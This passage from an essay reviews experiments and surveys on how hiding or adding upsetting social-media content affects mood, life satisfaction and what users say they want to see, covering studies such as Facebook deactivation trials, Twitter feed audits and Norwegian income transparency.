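| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.064 | 0.013 |
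| Add News | Added reliable news, up to 15% of the posts a person saw | −0.068 | −0.016 |
| All five together | | −0.038 | −0.003 |

The only significant results in the table are the falls in the Neely index for Challenging Stereotypes, Add News and all five rankings together.

The second ranking in the table is the only one designed to demote unpleasant posts, and it didn't raise the index. Its standard error of 0.019 makes a true gain of more than about 0.02 SD unlikely. This counts against the idea that a platform can easily raise recalled-experience scores by hiding toxic posts. But the demotion was mild. The system only reordered posts within the first batch that a site loaded, about 50 on X, and moved an average post by about 30% of the batch's length. Someone who scrolled through the whole batch still saw every toxic post in it. By comparison, a hostile post could drop 120 places in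 the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

The index may also change little when a single post is hidden. During an election, most people on X have probably seen something in the last two weeks that they consider bad for the world, and they would still answer yes if one such post were hidden.

### Why well-being and mood showed no change

None of the rankings changed WHO-5 scores. For all five together, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 SD, so a large effect is very unlikely. But the extension worked only in a desktop browser, where participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites. About half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total, so most of what that half saw probably came through phones and other platforms that the researchers couldn't alter. A partial change to a few minutes of daily reading was unlikely to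 have a visible effect on how rested or cheerful people felt over two weeks.

The WHO-5 result therefore gives little support to either side. It doesn't show that adding news is harmless, or that hiding news across a whole platform would leave well-being unchanged.

Stray and colleagues also asked about emotions within the feed, and found no significant effect. Participants rated how much they agreed that reading the platform today "makes me feel angry, sad, or disgusted". The extension showed one survey question a week, chosen at random from five, and collected only 2,297 answers to this one over the whole study, or about one for every four participants. In the experiment that demoted hostile posts on X, 574 people gave 3,057 ratings of anger within days.

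With so few answers, the estimate was −0.016 with a standard error of 0.282, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.57 and 0.54. If those are steps on the five-step answer scale, a change as large as the one in the earlier experiment would be about 0.2 and could easily go undetected. The researchers suggest that the low response rate may explain the null result. The null result doesn't contradict the finding that hostile posts make people angrier.

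### Two explanations for the worse experiences

Stray and colleagues don't know why the index fell under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. They suggest two explanations, which would have very different implications for hiding unsettling content.

One possible explanation is that the new posts were unpleasant. Negative news can cause negative feelings, and people may dislike reading things that contradict their beliefs. If so, the index falls when people see unsettling content, and a platform could raise it by removing such content.

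The other possible explanation is that the new posts, which came from accounts and pages the participants didn't follow, pushed out posts from ones they did. If so, the index fell because people lost something they valued, and a measure that captures that loss should fall.

Displacement can explain only part of the pattern. Add News deleted no posts, so it could at most push other posts further down. Challenging Stereotypes replaced posts, but so did Diverse Approval, which swapped every political post it found for one from a common pool, regardless of whom the user followed. Diverse Approval lowered the index by only 0.010 SD. The gap between its effect and that of Challenging Stereotypes is 0.054 SD, about twice the gap's likely error. The two differ more obviously in the posts they inserted. Diverse Approval chose posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would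 find valuable and engaging, while Challenging Stereotypes chose posts that went against what people expect of a party.

These posts weren't extreme, because the researchers had filtered out outrage bait, conspiracy theories, heavy pessimism and strongly partisan content. One example they gave the language model was a Democratic politician who rejects reparations for African Americans, and another was Texas producing more solar energy than California. For some of the posts, the system looked for points the user disagreed with from sources the user agreed with. If fairly polite disagreement is enough to lower the index, a platform that ranks by such an index has a reason to hide that disagreement.

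Across all five rankings, the index also fell more among Democrats (about 0.050 SD) than among everyone else (0.015 SD). The final survey came after the Democrats lost the election, when political news may have been especially painful for them. That would fit the first explanation, but the researchers didn't test it, and differences between subgroups often fail to replicate.

The answers to the four separate questions would help explain the fall. If it came from more people saying that something had affected them negatively, unpleasantness is the more likely cause. If it came from fewer people reporting a meaningful connection or learning something useful, displacement is more likely. The combined index can't separate the two. The report about the school's water would count as one good experience, because the mother learned something important, and one or two bad ones, because it upset her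 and she might well call it bad for the world. Hiding the report could therefore leave her score unchanged or raise it.

### From adding content to hiding it

These two rankings added unsettling content, so they are only indirect evidence about hiding it. But the control group, whose feed was the Add News feed without the extra news, reported better experiences. If a platform already ran Add News and then switched it off, its index would probably rise.

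But people can react differently to losing something than to never having had it. After six months with more news, some users would have got used to it and might miss it. The inserted posts also came from sources that participants hadn't chosen. A woman who follows her local paper may resent a national story that the system adds to her feed, and still be angry if the paper's stories disappear.

Memory makes the difference larger, because users can recall and report an upsetting story that the system added but not one that it withheld. Their answers therefore reflect little of the harm done by hiding a story.

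A team that decided launches by the Neely index alone would reject Add News. That might be a mistake, since Add News also reduced hostility between the parties by 0.044 SD. But it didn't improve people's scores when they judged whether five recent headlines were true. The estimate was slightly negative and not significant. So there is no direct evidence that users learned something valuable that the index doesn't measure, although such a short test would be unlikely to show whether they had learned of a warning about one school.

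The Challenging Stereotypes ranking led people to spend about 21 more seconds a day on X and to like, share and reply more. On Facebook, it reduced the time they spent. Ranking by engagement might therefore have kept the unexpected posts on X, while ranking by recalled experiences would have dropped them.

### Chronological feeds

Other experiments have changed feeds more broadly, but mostly to study politics. Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), switched users between X's algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Stray and colleagues report that this experiment found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no change in hostility between the parties. Earlier studies with Meta that introduced a chronological feed or demoted posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on hostility.

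A chronological feed is an imprecise test of hiding upsetting posts, because it changes thousands of the posts users see for reasons unrelated to how upsetting they are. If users became happier or less happy, researchers couldn't tell whether seeing less bad news was the cause.

The experiments by Piccardi and by Stray didn't measure life satisfaction, which has been measured in trials where people give up a platform completely. They also didn't measure whether users thought particular posts had been worth seeing, as an audit of Twitter's ranking did. Their evidence is therefore strongest for mood in the moment, weaker for recalled experiences, and absent for these two measures.

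| Study | Content changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Withheld some friends' posts with negative words | Words in users' own posts | 0.07 percentage points fewer negative words |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Demoted hostile political posts | Mood slider in the feed, 0 to 100 | Anger −5.05, sadness −3.68 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Demoted hostile political posts | Emotions recalled over a week | No significant change |
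| Kelly and Sharot | Assigned negative or neutral web pages | Mood after browsing | Worse after negative pages |
| Stray and colleagues | Promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones | Neely index | −0.016 SD, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues | Added reliable news | Neely index | −0.068 SD |
| Stray and colleagues | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes | Neely index | −0.064 SD |
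| Stray and colleagues | All five rankings together | WHO-5 well-being | −0.003 SD, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues | All five rankings together | Negative emotions, asked in the feed | No significant change, with few answers |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switched between algorithmic and chronological feeds | Engagement, political opinions, hostility between parties | Mixed for the first two, no change in hostility |

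## Losing or gaining a whole source of information

Hiding a tenth of a feed for a week may be too small a change to affect how people judge their lives. Some people have lost or gained a whole source of information, such as Facebook for a month, a foreign television service for decades, or a way to look up anyone's income. If life satisfaction responds to information at all, it should respond to changes this large. It did change in these cases, but something besides information usually changed at the same time.

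### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users in the autumn of 2018 for the smallest payment they would accept to stay off the site for four weeks. About 61% named less than $102. The researchers paid a random group of these people $102 to deactivate their accounts until just after the midterm elections, and used the others as a control group. They checked public profile pages and found that more than 90% of the paid group had done as agreed.

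| Outcome | Period the questions covered | Effect of deactivating (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Past four weeks | +0.12 |
| Happiness | Past four weeks | +0.08 |
| Less anxiety | Past four weeks | +0.10 |
| Less depression | Past four weeks | +0.09 |
| Daily text messages about mood | That moment, or the last ten minutes | +0.01 to +0.06, not significant |
| News knowledge | Past four weeks | −0.19 |

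The model of how scores change predicts the opposite order, with mood moving easily and life satisfaction hardly at all. Some of the discrepancy may be due to chance. The comparison included about 1,640 people, roughly a third of whom were paid to deactivate, so each estimate could easily be off by 0.05 SD. A true effect of 0.08 SD on both life satisfaction and mood would fit these results.

The wording of the questions also affects what the answers measure. Diener's life satisfaction questionnaire has no time frame, but Allcott and colleagues tied three of its statements to the month of the experiment to make a change easier to detect, as in "During the past 4 weeks, I was satisfied with my life". The answers are therefore closer to a survey taken after a four-week session than to a judgement of a whole life. Someone can report a good month without thinking that her life has become any better.

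Passing mood probably doesn't explain the gain. In the mood experiments, each SD of improvement in mood raised life satisfaction by an estimated 0.11 SD, roughly. At that rate, even the largest mood effect in the text messages would have raised life satisfaction by less than 0.01 SD. Most of the gain must come from how people judged the month looking back.

Participants who left Facebook had other changes to look back on besides missing posts. They estimated that leaving freed an hour a day. They spent more time watching television alone, on other solitary activities offline, and with friends and family. One participant had gone back to reading books and playing the piano. A ranking system that hides upsetting posts doesn't free up this time unless it makes the feed so dull that people close it.

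The paid group also knew less about recent news. They spent eight minutes a day less on news, a fall of 15%, and didn't make up for it with newspapers, radio or television. Deactivating lowered the average score on a ten-question news quiz by 0.14, from a control group average of 7.26. Two of the stories they were most likely to miss were Attorney General Jeff Sessions's resignation and Senator Elizabeth Warren's DNA test.

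Life satisfaction rose while knowledge fell. That could mean the life satisfaction measure missed a loss, or that the loss was small. I lean towards the second explanation for the facts on the quiz, since hardly anyone's life is worse for not knowing the results of Elizabeth Warren's DNA test. But the quiz had no questions about a participant's own town, friends or children, where a missed post could have mattered much more.

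Asked for a considered judgement, about 80% of the paid group agreed that deactivating had been good for them. Yet they were also more likely than the control group to agree that Facebook helps people follow the news, and to think that people would miss it if they used it less. One self-described introvert said in an interview that they had felt very cut off. These effects cancelled out when all the opinion questions were combined into one index. People had noticed both the relief and the loss, but their life satisfaction scores could show only the net gain.

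Unlike users whose feed is filtered without their knowledge, the participants knew roughly what they had given up, so they could notice the loss. They still put a high price on Facebook after a month away, and deactivating lowered the payment they wanted for another four weeks off by no more than 14%. Allcott and colleagues don't settle whether the surveys or the prices are the better guide to welfare.

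### The 2020 election trials

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger pair of trials, run before the next presidential election. The researchers worked with Meta to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Paying both groups to leave made it harder for people to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. It also means that the results measure the effect of five extra weeks away.

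The surveys asked people how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Instagram result is significant on its own, but not after correction for the many political outcomes tested in the same trials. The average effect is like moving about 4% of people from feeling happy "sometimes" to feeling happy "often".

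These trials didn't measure life satisfaction, so they can't confirm the 0.12 SD effect from 2018, but they make me more cautious about it. The 2018 trial found gains of 0.08 to 0.10 SD on similar questions about feelings, and the later estimates, from samples roughly ten times as large, are smaller. The life satisfaction effect might also shrink if the trial were repeated at that size.

The 2020 trials also recorded what some participants did on their phones, instead of asking them. Leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. For Instagram, all of the freed time went to other apps. Offline activities such as playing the piano may have been a less typical replacement than the 2018 self-reports suggested.

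The Instagram trial is a better test of content than the first Facebook trial because people spent about as long on their phones as before but saw different things there. If the small gain is real, it came from the difference between Instagram and whatever people used instead, such as TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. Those apps also have upsetting posts, and no one recorded which posts people had stopped seeing.

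The gain probably didn't come mainly from avoiding political posts. Only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 concerned politics, and the benefit of leaving Facebook didn't differ significantly between people who were more and less active in politics, or who followed more and fewer political and civic pages. If political posts had been the main source of distress, heavy followers of such pages should have gained noticeably more from losing them. Avoiding election content may still have helped, since people in the control groups reported worse emotional states around the vote, by 0.07 to 0.09 SD, and deactivating removed more than half of that drop.

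The largest Instagram effect, 0.111 SD, was among women aged 18 to 24. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs replicating. Still, it fits the common worry that Instagram makes young women compare themselves unfavourably with others. The content that unsettles them there may more often be a friend's holiday photographs than a political argument.

### Following the news and avoiding it

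Studies of news deal with content closer to what a mood target would hide. In de Hoog and Verboon's *Is the news making us unhappy?* (2020), 63 people reported the news they had seen and how they felt, five times a day for ten days. When they perceived the news as more negative, they felt worse. The strength of the link depended on how personally relevant the news was, but not on how neurotic or extraverted they were.

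Bad news probably hurts most when it is relevant to the reader. If so, a system ranking by mood would be most likely to hide the stories that concern a person most closely. A report of lead in the water at her son's school would upset the mother far more than one about a town she has never visited, so the system would rank the school report lower.

The diary can't show whether the bleak news or the low mood came first, because someone who already feels low may see the same headline as bleaker. Brief experiments deal with that problem. For *Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, psychologists showed some people two to four minutes of real material about COVID on Twitter or YouTube and compared them with people who saw none. The news left people feeling worse, as the same psychologists recall in *Buffering the effects of bad news*, which is good evidence about its effect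 over the next few minutes.

The only evidence for longer periods comes from surveys. *News consumption and its unpleasant side effect* (2017) followed 2,767 people and linked watching hard news (politics and public affairs) on television to a worse trend in mental well-being, and soft news to a marginally better one. *The up-down-up pandemic news experience* reports a Dutch survey in which avoiding news slightly improved people's mental well-being, but their well-being didn't predict whether they avoided it. In Britain, two-thirds of people who avoided COVID news said one reason was its bad effect on their mood.

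I would discount the sizes of such correlations. When Allcott and colleagues correlated Facebook use with well-being in their own sample, the apparent harm was almost three times as large as the harm they found by experiment. In the 2020 data, similar methods were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when they tracked the same people over time.

These studies measured mood and mental well-being but not life satisfaction. In experiments published in 2025, Sacha Altay and colleagues focused on knowledge instead. They asked people in France and Germany to follow either news accounts or accounts on subjects such as cooking for two weeks, on Instagram or WhatsApp. The news followers learned more about current affairs and became better at telling true stories from false ones. The main findings give an estimate of what people would have learned from hidden news,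 but they don't show whether the better-informed followers were any more satisfied with their lives.

### Norwegians look up their neighbours' incomes

In 2001, Norwegian tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could see what anyone else earned. The records were already public, but few people had consulted them on paper. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29% after the change, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

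This is the strongest evidence here that true information can change life satisfaction for years. It also supports the worry about the cleaner who never sees what other cleaners earn.

The gap can widen whether the average rises, falls or stays the same. Suppose richer people averaged 8 out of 10 and poorer people 7, and transparency widened the gap from 1 point to 1.21. If the poor lost 0.21 and the rich stayed where they were, a system that maximised the average would hide the records from everyone. If the rich gained 0.21 and the poor lost nothing, the same system would publish them. If the rich gained 0.105 and the poor lost 0.105, the average would stay at 7.5, and a company that looked only at averages would conclude that publishing incomes doesn't affect anybody.

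A personalised system could score even higher by showing well-off users how far ahead they are and hiding the same figures from everyone below them, including the people with the best reason to ask for a raise.

The Norwegian change is still an imperfect test of hiding, because the website let people see others' incomes and also exposed their own. A man on a low wage may have been less satisfied because he found out what his neighbours earned, or because he knew that they, and his children's classmates, could find out what he earned. Hiding other people's incomes from his feed would help only with the first problem.

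### West German television and the uncensored internet

Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal was too weak in and around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), using surveys of East Germans that the regime had kept secret. They found that people who watched West German television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with the regime, although there was some reason to expect that a nightly view of a richer, freer country would make them discontented.

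The study's explanation is that East Germans watched West German television mainly for entertainment. The broadcasts carried news that the government would have liked to suppress, but also many films and series, and the pleasure of watching those seems to have outweighed any effect of the news. The news may still have made people less content, but the study estimates only the combined effect of news and entertainment.

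People around Dresden also knew what they were missing, and other East Germans joked about the area as the "valley of the clueless". Some of the lower satisfaction there may have been resentment at being left out, in which case people were less satisfied partly because they noticed a loss. Satisfaction with life in East Germany is also partly a political opinion, so a question about it differs from the Cantril ladder question.

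The Norwegian and East German results are compatible if information about better-off people can have more than one effect. Norwegians learned about colleagues and neighbours, whom they could hardly avoid comparing themselves with. East Germans mostly watched entertainment from another country and may have simply enjoyed it.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting round China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. We can't use the experiment as a cleaner test of whether censorship keeps people content, because life satisfaction wasn't among its main outcomes, which were media use, knowledge, beliefs about the economy, political attitudes and intended behaviour.

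Chen and Yang's study does bear on whether people miss what they can't see. Access alone had little effect, since most students didn't use it to read politically sensitive news. But when the researchers encouraged some of them to read foreign outlets for a few months, many continued after the encouragement stopped, and their views of the economy and the government changed for the long term. A platform that had surveyed the students beforehand would have found little demand for material that many of them later chose to read. This is a problem for any measure that relies on people asking for what is missing.

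### News of a bombing

An attack elsewhere in the country reaches most people only as news, so it is a rough test of how one very bad story affects well-being. On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish of the Boston Marathon. Clark, Stancanelli and Doyle (2020), in *The Impact of Terrorism on Well-being*, used a daily American survey in which people rate how they felt during the previous day's activities. They compared answers from just before and just after the bombing, and used the weeks around the 2012 marathon to account for the effect of the race itself. Well-being immediately fell by a third of a standard deviation, and the effect didn't last beyond a week.

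The survey measured feelings but not life evaluation, so it can't show whether the two diverged. Other researchers have found lower life satisfaction after attacks in Europe, while evidence from Israel suggests that people there were surprisingly hard to demoralise. These results come from different attacks and countries, so they are a poor basis for comparing measures.

Distance seems to matter a great deal. An earlier version of the Boston paper, *The Impact of Terrorism on Individual Well-being*, estimated a larger overall fall, of half an SD, and broke it down by place. Happiness fell by 1.75 points on a scale from 0 to 6 in Massachusetts and nearby states, and by 0.23 points in the rest of the country, which wasn't significant. The paper also cites a study of the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which distress in Britain rose by only about 7% of an SD.

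The estimate for the nearby states comes from about 700 people over two years, so its size is very uncertain. If the pattern is right, though, hiding news of the bombing would raise mood most among people in and around Boston, and a feed tuned to mood would hide it from them first. That would be absurd, since people there followed the news because they needed it. During the manhunt, the authorities told a million Bostonians to stay indoors, and the city police's Twitter following rose from 54,000 to 264,000.

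Clark and colleagues write that if further research shows that repeated exposure to news of attacks does lasting damage, less coverage, or encouraging people to watch less of it, might protect them. I find this persuasive for someone in Oregon watching the same explosion over and over. But their data can't show who should see less. Nearby residents were upset by the bombing, the manhunt and the shutdown of the city as well as by the coverage, and hiding posts removes only the coverage.

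A team that relied on annual averages would have missed all of this. When the economists compared all of 2013 with all of 2012, the bombing had no significant effect on any of their measures of feeling. A week of fear barely changes a yearly average, so the average would also miss the relief from hiding news of the bombing that week.

### Why the results point in different directions

Each of these changes bundled information with something else.

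| Change | Measure | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks off Facebook | Life satisfaction over the past four weeks | Rose | More free time, some of it spent with other people |
| Five extra weeks off Instagram | Feelings recalled over four weeks | Rose slightly | More time in other apps |
| Searchable tax records in Norway | Life satisfaction | Gap between rich and poor widened | Others could look up your income |
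| West German television | Satisfaction with life in East Germany | Higher with access | More entertainment |
| Boston Marathon bombing | Feelings on the previous day | Fell for about a week | The attack and the manhunt |

The effect of losing a source depends a good deal on what replaces it. Losing Facebook may have helped people because they spent some of that time having dinner with friends, whereas those without West German television were left with East German television. A ranking system replaces a hidden post with the next one in the queue, so the effect of hiding the water report depends partly on whether the mother sees a recipe or a quarrel instead.

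The results also depend on whether the information changes the standard by which people judge their lives. Income records seem to change it, in different ways for rich and poor people, while a quiz question about the attorney general probably doesn't. This is some reason to expect that hiding comparisons with other people would raise life satisfaction more reliably than hiding unwelcome opinions, though none of these studies compared the two.

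None of the studies isolates the effect of a feed removing particular upsetting posts without telling anyone, while people go on using the site as before. To isolate it, researchers would have to replace those posts with neutral ones for some months, track how much time people spent on the site, and measure life satisfaction with a survey outside the app. They would also have to find out what happened to people who missed something important, since the satisfaction answers might not show it.

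The size of such a trial depends on how much of the harm comes from the upsetting posts. Suppose they make up a tenth of the feed, and that leaving the platform raises life satisfaction by 0.12 SD. If those posts cause the whole effect, hiding them might also raise life satisfaction by 0.12 SD, and the trial would need about 1,100 people per group to detect the gain. If they do no more damage than any other tenth of the feed, the gain would be 0.012 SD, and the trial would need about 110,000 people per group. Its total size would then be more than six times that of the two 2020 trials combined.

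## Studies of what people say is worth seeing

Of the four measures, reflective endorsement seems the most likely to fall when a system hides something valuable, because people can want to see a post even though it upset them. A platform can't collect ratings of posts that nobody saw, but researchers can gather posts that a ranking passed over and ask about those too. One team did this on Twitter, and another compared what Facebook users said they wanted to see with the order of their feeds. The two audits suggest opposite answers on whether following people's stated wishes would narrow what they see.

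### Eight hundred Twitter users rate their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't read the posts yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each post, whether the person wanted "to be shown tweets like" it when using Twitter. People could answer yes, no or indifferent.

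People wanted to see the posts Twitter picked only slightly more than chronological posts, by 0.06 SD, and they wanted to see its political picks less than the political posts in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. According to the supplement to the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues, people said they did not want to see 22% of the political posts Twitter picked, compared with 16% of those in the chronological feed.

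The researchers then worked out what a feed based on these answers would contain. Each person's sets had about two posts in common, leaving roughly 18 different ones. Each post scored 1 for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the feed, with ties broken at random. A variant subtracted half a point from any post that was hostile to the left or the right.

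| Difference from the chronological feed (SD) | Twitter's ranking | Rebuilt timeline | Variant with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the posts | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship of the posts | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility between left and right | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
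| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

Nobody used the rebuilt timeline. The figures average people's answers about the posts in it, so they can't show how anyone would feel after a month with such a feed. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

The rebuilt timeline made readers much less angry than Twitter's own ranking did, but still slightly angrier than the chronological feed did. For political posts alone, the increase over the chronological feed was 0.14 SD. So people want some posts that anger them, and ranking by what they want won't remove every post that worsens their mood.

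### Which posts the rebuilt timeline dropped

The rebuilt timeline was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked timeline, almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both, making up 33% of political posts in the rebuilt timeline and 34% in Twitter's. Of the three feeds, the rebuilt one had the largest share of posts from the reader's own side and the smallest share from the other.

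This system would probably show the accusation against the popular mayor to his opponents but not to his supporters. The same pattern appears in people's answers about real posts.

Participants had each post in front of them when they answered, so ignorance can't explain their answers. A supporter who has read the accusation and doesn't want posts like it sees no loss in having them hidden, and he might well approve if someone told him they were.

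The order of the survey questions may have made the answers less considered than they look. People rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad a post made them before they said whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they had also already said how the post made them feel about the left and the right, and whether it was hostile. Earlier questions can shift later answers, as Gallup found with its life ladder. Someone who has just reported that a post made him extremely angry may be quicker to say he doesn't want more like it. The researchers didn't vary the order, so nobody knows how much this mattered.

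### A pool of 18 posts

The ranking could reflect little of what people wanted most, because there were so few posts to choose from. People said yes to about 64% of the posts, or 11 of the 18, and the ranking had ten places. For a typical user, this mostly meant removing the posts that got a no or an indifferent answer, then dropping one wanted post at random. The three possible answers also couldn't distinguish a post that someone would be glad to see from one they would be furious to miss.

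Milli and colleagues point out that users might welcome civil posts from the other political side, but that these may have been rare in the study's pool, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform choosing from a thousand candidate posts could look for them.

A larger pool could also make the narrowing worse. If people wanted 64% of a thousand candidates, there would be 640 wanted posts for perhaps a hundred places, and a post that left the reader indifferent would never appear. In the audit, some posts that users felt indifferent about got in because those users had said yes to fewer than ten. Many people may feel indifferent about a reasonable argument from the other party, so such an argument is more likely to appear when the pool is small.

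### Breaking ties against hostility

The variant with the hostility penalty satisfied people's wishes as well as the plain version did. A hostile post that the reader wanted scored 0.5, still higher than a post the reader was indifferent to, so the penalty affected only the order of posts that had received the same answer. Attacks on the other side fell to 17% of political posts, and Milli and colleagues found that the variant did not favour the reader's own side as the plain version did.

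This result is encouraging because it suggests that ranking by people's wishes doesn't have to produce one-sided feeds. So many posts tied that a platform could halve the attacks without replacing a post someone said they wanted with one they said they didn't.

But the penalty could not restore a post that the reader had rejected. It made the feed more balanced only by changing which approved posts people saw, which removed attacks they would have enjoyed. The mayor's supporter still wouldn't see the accusation. The mayor's opponents might not see it either, since it would probably count as hostile and rank below any equally approved post that was friendlier.

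### Facebook friends of another race or religion

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), a study of Facebook, found that what people said they wanted was less biased towards their own group than what the feed showed them. The researchers first tested in a laboratory whether people favour their own group more when they choose quickly. Participants picked films recommended by strangers, and the researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the stranger's race and gender. A name suggesting the participant's own group raised the chance of choosing a film by 1.4 percentage points when participants had plenty of time and by 3.1 points when they were rushed. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in either condition.

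The researchers also trained ranking models on these choices. In the first experiment, the model trained on rushed choices ranked recommendations from the user's own group 2.7 places higher on average, while the model trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher. The gap was similar in the second experiment (3.3 places against 1.9), even though participants' choices had shown no clear bias. A model averages over many choices, so it can learn a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves.

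For the audit, 662 Facebook users in the United States shared their screens over Zoom. Interviewers went through the first 60 posts in each feed and asked users to rate every post by a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to"). The question included a reminder that Facebook had more posts than it could show. Among posts that people wanted equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than those by friends of another race. In a parallel audit of 200 users in India, the gap between friends of the same religion and friends of another religion was 1.11 places.

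For 104 of the American users, the researchers could compare three sets of ten posts.

| Set of posts | Share from the user's own racial group |
|---|---|
| The ten the user most wanted | 44.7% |
| The first ten that Facebook showed | 50.5% |
| The last ten the user reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Agan and colleagues found that a feed of each user's ten most-wanted posts would have contained more posts by friends of other races than the top of Facebook's own feed did, though they didn't re-rank anyone's feed. In this case, ranking by users' considered judgements would protect posts that ranking by their quick reactions would push down.

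### Why the two audits disagree

Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on reflection, whereas their preference for their own race may be more automatic and weaken when they stop to think. If so, asking people for considered judgements would correct the racial bias but not the political one.

The two audits also counted different things. The Facebook audit classified posts by who wrote them, so posts from the other group could include a Hindu friend's wedding photographs, which don't contradict anything a Muslim user believes. On Twitter, a political post counted as being from the other side because of the opinion in it, so the reader had something to disagree with.

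People may also have hidden their racial preferences from the interviewers, since it is much more acceptable to say that you don't want to read the other party's posts than to say it about Black friends' posts. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed it. To conceal a bias, people would also have had to keep track of their ratings over dozens of posts. I find these two points fairly convincing.

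Their other argument is weaker. Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable racial bias once the researchers accounted for users' answers, and they see no reason why people would distort their answers about posts but not about suggested friends. But for suggested friends, users said how familiar the person was, and few people would feel pressure to lie about that.

Other differences between the audits could matter too. Facebook users rated posts by people they had accepted as friends, while Twitter's ranking could also recommend posts by strangers. The Facebook question was about the post itself, and the Twitter question was about posts like it. A white user might be glad to see one Black friend's post about a protest and still not want a feed full of posts about protests.

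The distinction between authors and opinions seems the most likely explanation, because it would produce both results even if both audits were exactly right. Ranking by users' considered judgements could then make people from other groups more visible, as long as they don't say anything unwelcome. To check this, researchers could ask the same users about both kinds of post, including posts in which a friend from another group says something the user would rather not hear.

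### Posts about experiences of racism

A neighbour might post that a shop assistant followed her around because she is Black. Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, studied real posts from a social network for neighbourhoods. When users described being targets of racism themselves, five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, flagged the posts as toxic disproportionately often. Human users also flagged them disproportionately often.

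Flagging a post is an explicit judgement, so explicit judgements don't always protect minority experiences. But users who flag a post are answering a different question from the ones in the two audits. They can think a post breaks the rules and still have found it worth reading, so a platform that treats flags as evidence of what people value will confuse the two judgements.

The classifiers' errors also matter for rankings that don't seem to depend on users' opinions. A system that demotes "toxic" posts can hide descriptions of racism along with racist posts, because both may contain the same slur. Its designers could then see users' mood improve and believe they had removed only abuse.

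In a follow-up experiment, seeing such suppression gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and of their place in it. This harm reaches people who neither wrote nor flagged the post, but only if they notice the suppression. They are less likely to notice when a system quietly moves the post down the feed.

Lee and colleagues then found that reframing the platform's guidelines reduced this silencing among people across the political spectrum. If different instructions can change which posts people want removed, their first answers weren't fixed preferences that a system could simply measure. The wording of survey questions probably has a similar effect. A company that asks "Is this post appropriate for the community?" may hide more accounts of racism than one that asks whether the post helped the reader understand a neighbour.

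### What people think should spread

When asked in general terms, Americans largely agree about what platforms should promote. For *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2024), Rathje, Robertson and colleagues surveyed 511 adults chosen to match the US population by age, gender and race or ethnicity. Respondents thought divisive and negative content, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but usually didn't. These views were only weakly related to people's politics or social media use.

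This agreement would be hard to turn into a ranking. The report of lead in a school's water is negative but also accurate and educational, so the same respondent's answers count both for and against it. People can also agree that divisive posts shouldn't spread while disagreeing about which posts are divisive. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit may well have agreed with the general principle, yet using their answers about particular posts barely reduced attacks on the other side.

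Researchers can also study what people endorse by asking about their values and comparing these with the posts they see. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to them. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's algorithm amplified were slightly negatively correlated with users' own values, at −0.15.

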